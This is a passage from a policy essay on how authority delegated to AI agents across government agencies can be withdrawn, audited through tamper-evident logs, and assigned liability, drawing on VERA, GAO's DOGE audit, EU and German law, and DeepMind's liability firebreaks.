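Late answers could expose the government to damages. Section 7431 of the US tax code lets taxpayers sue the government when an officer or employee knowingly or negligently discloses their return information unlawfully, and sets damages of at least $1,000 for each act. If a court counted each of the 300 late answers as such a disclosure, the 30-second interval could cost the government $300,000. The government could argue that the agent is not an employee, but a court might then ask whether the employee who chose the interval was negligent.

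### Two routes to the same agent

Cancelling a request is harder when one agent works on several requests. Suppose the Tax Agency's matching agent also handles the Housing Agency's repair grants, which a different official requested. If the Tax Agency shuts down every agent that received authority through the rent-support request, the repair grants stop too. If it leaves the matching agent running because the agent still has a valid task, the agent might continue rent-support work under the repair-grant authority.

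Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the hand-overs as a graph G, in which each link *e* passes authority from one agent to another. Reach(G) is the set of agents that an unbroken route connects to a trusted starting point. If an official withdraws one link, the agents that should lose authority are

**T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)**

The backslash means "except those in", so T(e) contains only agents whose routes all used the withdrawn link. The matching agent still has the repair-grant route, so it keeps its authority, and so do the agents that depend on it.

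Liu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on 500 recorded runs of AI agents. In all 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had a second valid route, their rule preserved that route, while a rule that cut off everything below the withdrawn link removed it. The other simple rule followed links only within one organisation and missed agents elsewhere in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. The runs came from 25 controlled set-ups, each repeated 20 times, so they show that these errors occur but not how common they would be in government.

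When two links are withdrawn together, the software has to remove both before looking for routes. If the Housing Agency cancels both programmes and the software considers each cancellation separately, it finds a surviving route each time and leaves the matching agent active. In randomly generated graphs, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

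VERA keeps an agent active as long as any one route of authority to it survives. This rule does not fit a request between agencies, because the matching agent needs both a housing purpose and the releasing official's approval. If the releasing official withdraws approval, a route from the Housing Agency still exists, so VERA would wrongly leave the agent active. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies requiring several approvals need a different rule.

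Zhu and Wang provide one by recording every smallest set of approvals that would be sufficient. For the matching agent, these sets are:

- the rent-support official and the releasing official
- the repair-grant official and the releasing official

Cancelling rent support leaves the repair-grant set intact, but withdrawing the releasing official's approval invalidates both sets. Work that relied on a cancelled set may continue only if the software explicitly moves it to another set that covers that work. The repair-grant approval does not cover rent-support questions, so work on those must stop even though the agent keeps running.

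### A record that an auditor can rebuild

To find out afterwards whether everyone stopped in time, an auditor needs a record that nobody can quietly rewrite. One design puts into each entry the digest of the entry before it:

**Dᵢ = H(eventᵢ, Dᵢ₋₁)**

Changing any event changes its digest, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. If all three agencies wrote to one such log, the rent-support check might look like this:

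| Entry | Time | Agency | Event | Relies on or responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:50 | Housing | Caseworker starts the check | None |
| 2 | 09:00 | Housing | Requesting official signs the request | Entry 1 |
| 3 | 09:20 | Tax | Releasing official approves the answers | Entry 2 |
| 4 | 09:30 | Tax | Funds official approves up to $5,000 | Entry 2 |
| 5 | 09:31 | Computing | Matching job starts | Entry 4 |
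| 6 | 13:40 | Tax | Agent sends answers 1 to 400 | Entries 2 and 3 |
| 7 | 14:00:00 | Housing | Requesting official cancels | Entry 2 |
| 8 | 14:00:11 | Tax | Agent looks up applicant 512 | Entries 2 and 3 |
| 9 | 14:00:30 | Tax | Agent finds the cancellation and stops | Entry 7 |

Suppose applicant 512 complains. The auditor first recomputes the digests to make sure nobody has altered the log. If the Tax Agency had changed the time in entry 8 to 13:59, for example, the entry's digest would no longer match the one in entry 9. The auditor then follows the last column back from entry 8 to the two officials who approved the look-up and the caseworker who started the check. Entry 7 shows that the look-up came 11 seconds too late, and entry 9 shows that the agent stopped at its next scheduled check, so the fault lies in the length of the interval between scheduled checks.

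An organisation that controls the whole log could change entry 8 and recompute every later digest. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest digest to somebody else. VERA's log publishes signed checkpoints with the number of entries and a digest of the history, so anyone who has seen a checkpoint can detect a shortened or replaced log. A digest cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Unless the software adds a secret random number first, a digest also cannot hide a yes-or-no answer, because anyone can compute the digests of both answers and see which one matches.

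In practice, each agency would probably keep its own log. The Housing Agency would hold entries 1, 2 and 7, the Tax Agency entries 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the Computing Agency entry 5. Even if every log were intact, the auditor could no longer be sure that the cancellation came before the look-up, because the two agencies' clocks might not match. The Tax Agency's log would show that its officials approved some request, but if it stored only a reference number, the auditor would have to get the list of names from the Housing Agency.

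The agencies can fix this by exchanging signed receipts at every hand-over and keeping full copies of the messages they receive. *RAILS* (2026), a design for trade between AI agents, has both the delegating agent and the accepting agent sign a task's terms, and uses the resulting chain of digests to trace fault. A signed receipt would also show when the Tax Agency received the cancellation.

### When agencies do not answer the auditor

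Auditors cannot use even a well-designed log if they cannot get it. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, ran into this problem when it examined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025. His order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full access to unclassified records and computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29, covers an 18-month audit of DOGE teams' access at six agencies.

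Four of the agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change personal data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not tell GAO which systems the teams could use. Three agencies provided limited evidence of their safeguards, and the other three provided none. The Department of Education, for example, supplied signed computer-use rules for five of its six team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth, according to the summary of GAO's *DOGE*.

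Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO could not audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Three other agencies gave litigation or the nature of the information as their reason, according to Bracken (2026) in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records and that it had routinely obtained such information in earlier audits.

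GAO's audit of the National Labor Relations Board went better. Once the board supplied its access request forms and sign-in logs, these ordinary records were enough for GAO to check whether DOGE staff had entered the board's personnel systems. GAO found no evidence that they had during the period it reviewed.

An audit of AI agents would depend on the same cooperation as an audit of DOGE's human teams, but from more agencies. GAO can sue for records, though a federal court dismissed its suit against Vice President Cheney in *Walker v. Cheney* (2002). Depositing the records in an independent archive as the work happens would be safer. The Tax Agency's data server could withhold each answer until the archive confirms that it has stored the log entry. The archive would need the entry itself, in encrypted form, because a digest is useful only if somebody produces the original record. The auditor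 would also need a way to decrypt the entry without the agencies' consent, which would make the archive an attractive target and require strict rules on its use.

### Who answers to a wrongly refused applicant

Suppose a tenant earned $31,000 in 2025, but the Tax Agency's agent confuses her with another person with the same name who earned $52,000 and answers "no". The Housing Agency then refuses her rent support without checking the answer. Both agencies have made a mistake, and the tenant can't see either agency's log.

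**Responsibility by function** holds each agency to its own part of the work. German law divides responsibility between the two authorities this way, and a US judge held the IRS to its own duties when it tried to rely on ICE's word. The Privacy Act also lets a person sue an agency whose inaccurate record leads to an adverse decision, but damages require an intentional or wilful failure. This division is fair between the agencies and gives each a reason to be careful, but it is hard on the tenant, who must first work out whether the error lay in the request, the match or the decision.

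**Responsibility with the deciding agency** gives her a single agency to go to. Under section 78 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an applicant generally sues the public body whose authority refused the application, regardless of who supplied the facts. The US matching rules similarly make the agency that refuses a benefit responsible for verifying the facts first. The Housing Agency can reverse its refusal quickly, but it cannot correct the tax file or explain the mistaken match. It may also have too little money or influence to make the Tax Agency improve its software.

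Under **joint responsibility**, she can claim her whole loss from either agency, and the agencies then divide the cost. Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for this when several organisations are involved in the same data processing and each is responsible for the damage. Joint responsibility helped a businessman in *Kočner v Europol* (2024). Slovak authorities had asked Europol, the EU's police agency, to extract data from his phones, and his intimate messages later appeared in the press. The Court of Justice ruled that he had to show that unlawful processing had occurred during the cooperation, but not which authority had caused it. It ordered Europol to pay him €2,000. The ruling relied on a specific provision in Europol's founding regulation, so it does not establish a general rule for national agencies.

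If agencies were jointly responsible, the Tax Agency might have to pay for housing decisions it never saw, which could make agencies reluctant to share data. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents, suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. In its examples, an agent's provider is responsible for acting outside the permitted scope or ignoring a withdrawal of authority. On that principle, the Tax Agency would bear the cost of the mistaken match and the late look-ups, and the Housing Agency would bear the cost of the missing verification.

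The three rules can work together because they solve different problems. The deciding agency should reopen the case, since only it can grant the rent support. The agencies should be jointly liable for any compensation, so that the tenant does not have to reconstruct the delegation chain. They can then use their records to divide the cost by function. This division still shows which agency has to change its system when all the agencies belong to one government, even though it may then only move money between public budgets.

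Responsibility is easier to assign in public agencies than in companies, because a statute names the body that must decide. Srinivasan (2026) notes that an employer's liability for its agents' acts normally depends on finding a principal who authorised them, which is difficult when AI agents from several companies call on one another. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that the AI acted by itself, but does not specify which of the companies can no longer use it.

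### Google DeepMind's liability firebreaks

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a way to keep responsibility from disappearing in longer chains, based on a series of contracts. If agent A gives B a task and B gives part of it to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it. B sends A a signed report on C, and A checks B's work and its supervision of C. If C causes a loss, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C.

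As a chain grows, nobody can reasonably expect the person who started it to check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions. A permanent record of each hand-over would show who delegated what to whom.

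The border between two agencies is a natural place for a firebreak. The Tax Agency would answer to the Housing Agency for its own sub-agents and for the Computing Agency's work, so the caseworker would not have to inspect either. When the Tax Agency's agent needed $5,000, it would stop and ask. Under the DeepMind proposal it would ask the human principal, normally the person who set the task, but here it has to ask the Tax Agency's funds official.

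An AI agent also cannot legally accept liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an agent has no registered legal identity through which consequences can reach it or the person behind it. The agency would have to accept liability on its agent's behalf, through an official with the power to do so. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act could stop that official from accepting unlimited liability, so a firebreak between federal agencies would need a fixed ceiling or statutory authorization.

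Liability may also fail to change an agent's behaviour. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that human operators take care partly because mistakes could affect their own future, while the consequences of an AI system's mistake fall outside the process that chose the action. Tomašev and colleagues rely on reputation scores, deposits that an agent can forfeit, and competition for work. These incentives are weak for a tax authority, since no rival can take over its files. Liability can still influence the officials who configure the agent and decide how often it checks whether its authority has been withdrawn.

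Stopping to ask a human risks creating the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues warn against, in which a person without real control joins the chain mainly to absorb the blame. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how this can happen with AI agents. The agent that coordinates a task has formal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, and the sub-agents control the details without knowing the wider context, so a human operator who could not have prevented the failure gets the blame. The releasing official would be in that position if they approved a sound plan and a sub-agent then confused two taxpayers. The Tax Agency as an institution should instead be responsible for the match, and the official should be personally responsible only for faults that the approval screen showed and that there was time to catch.
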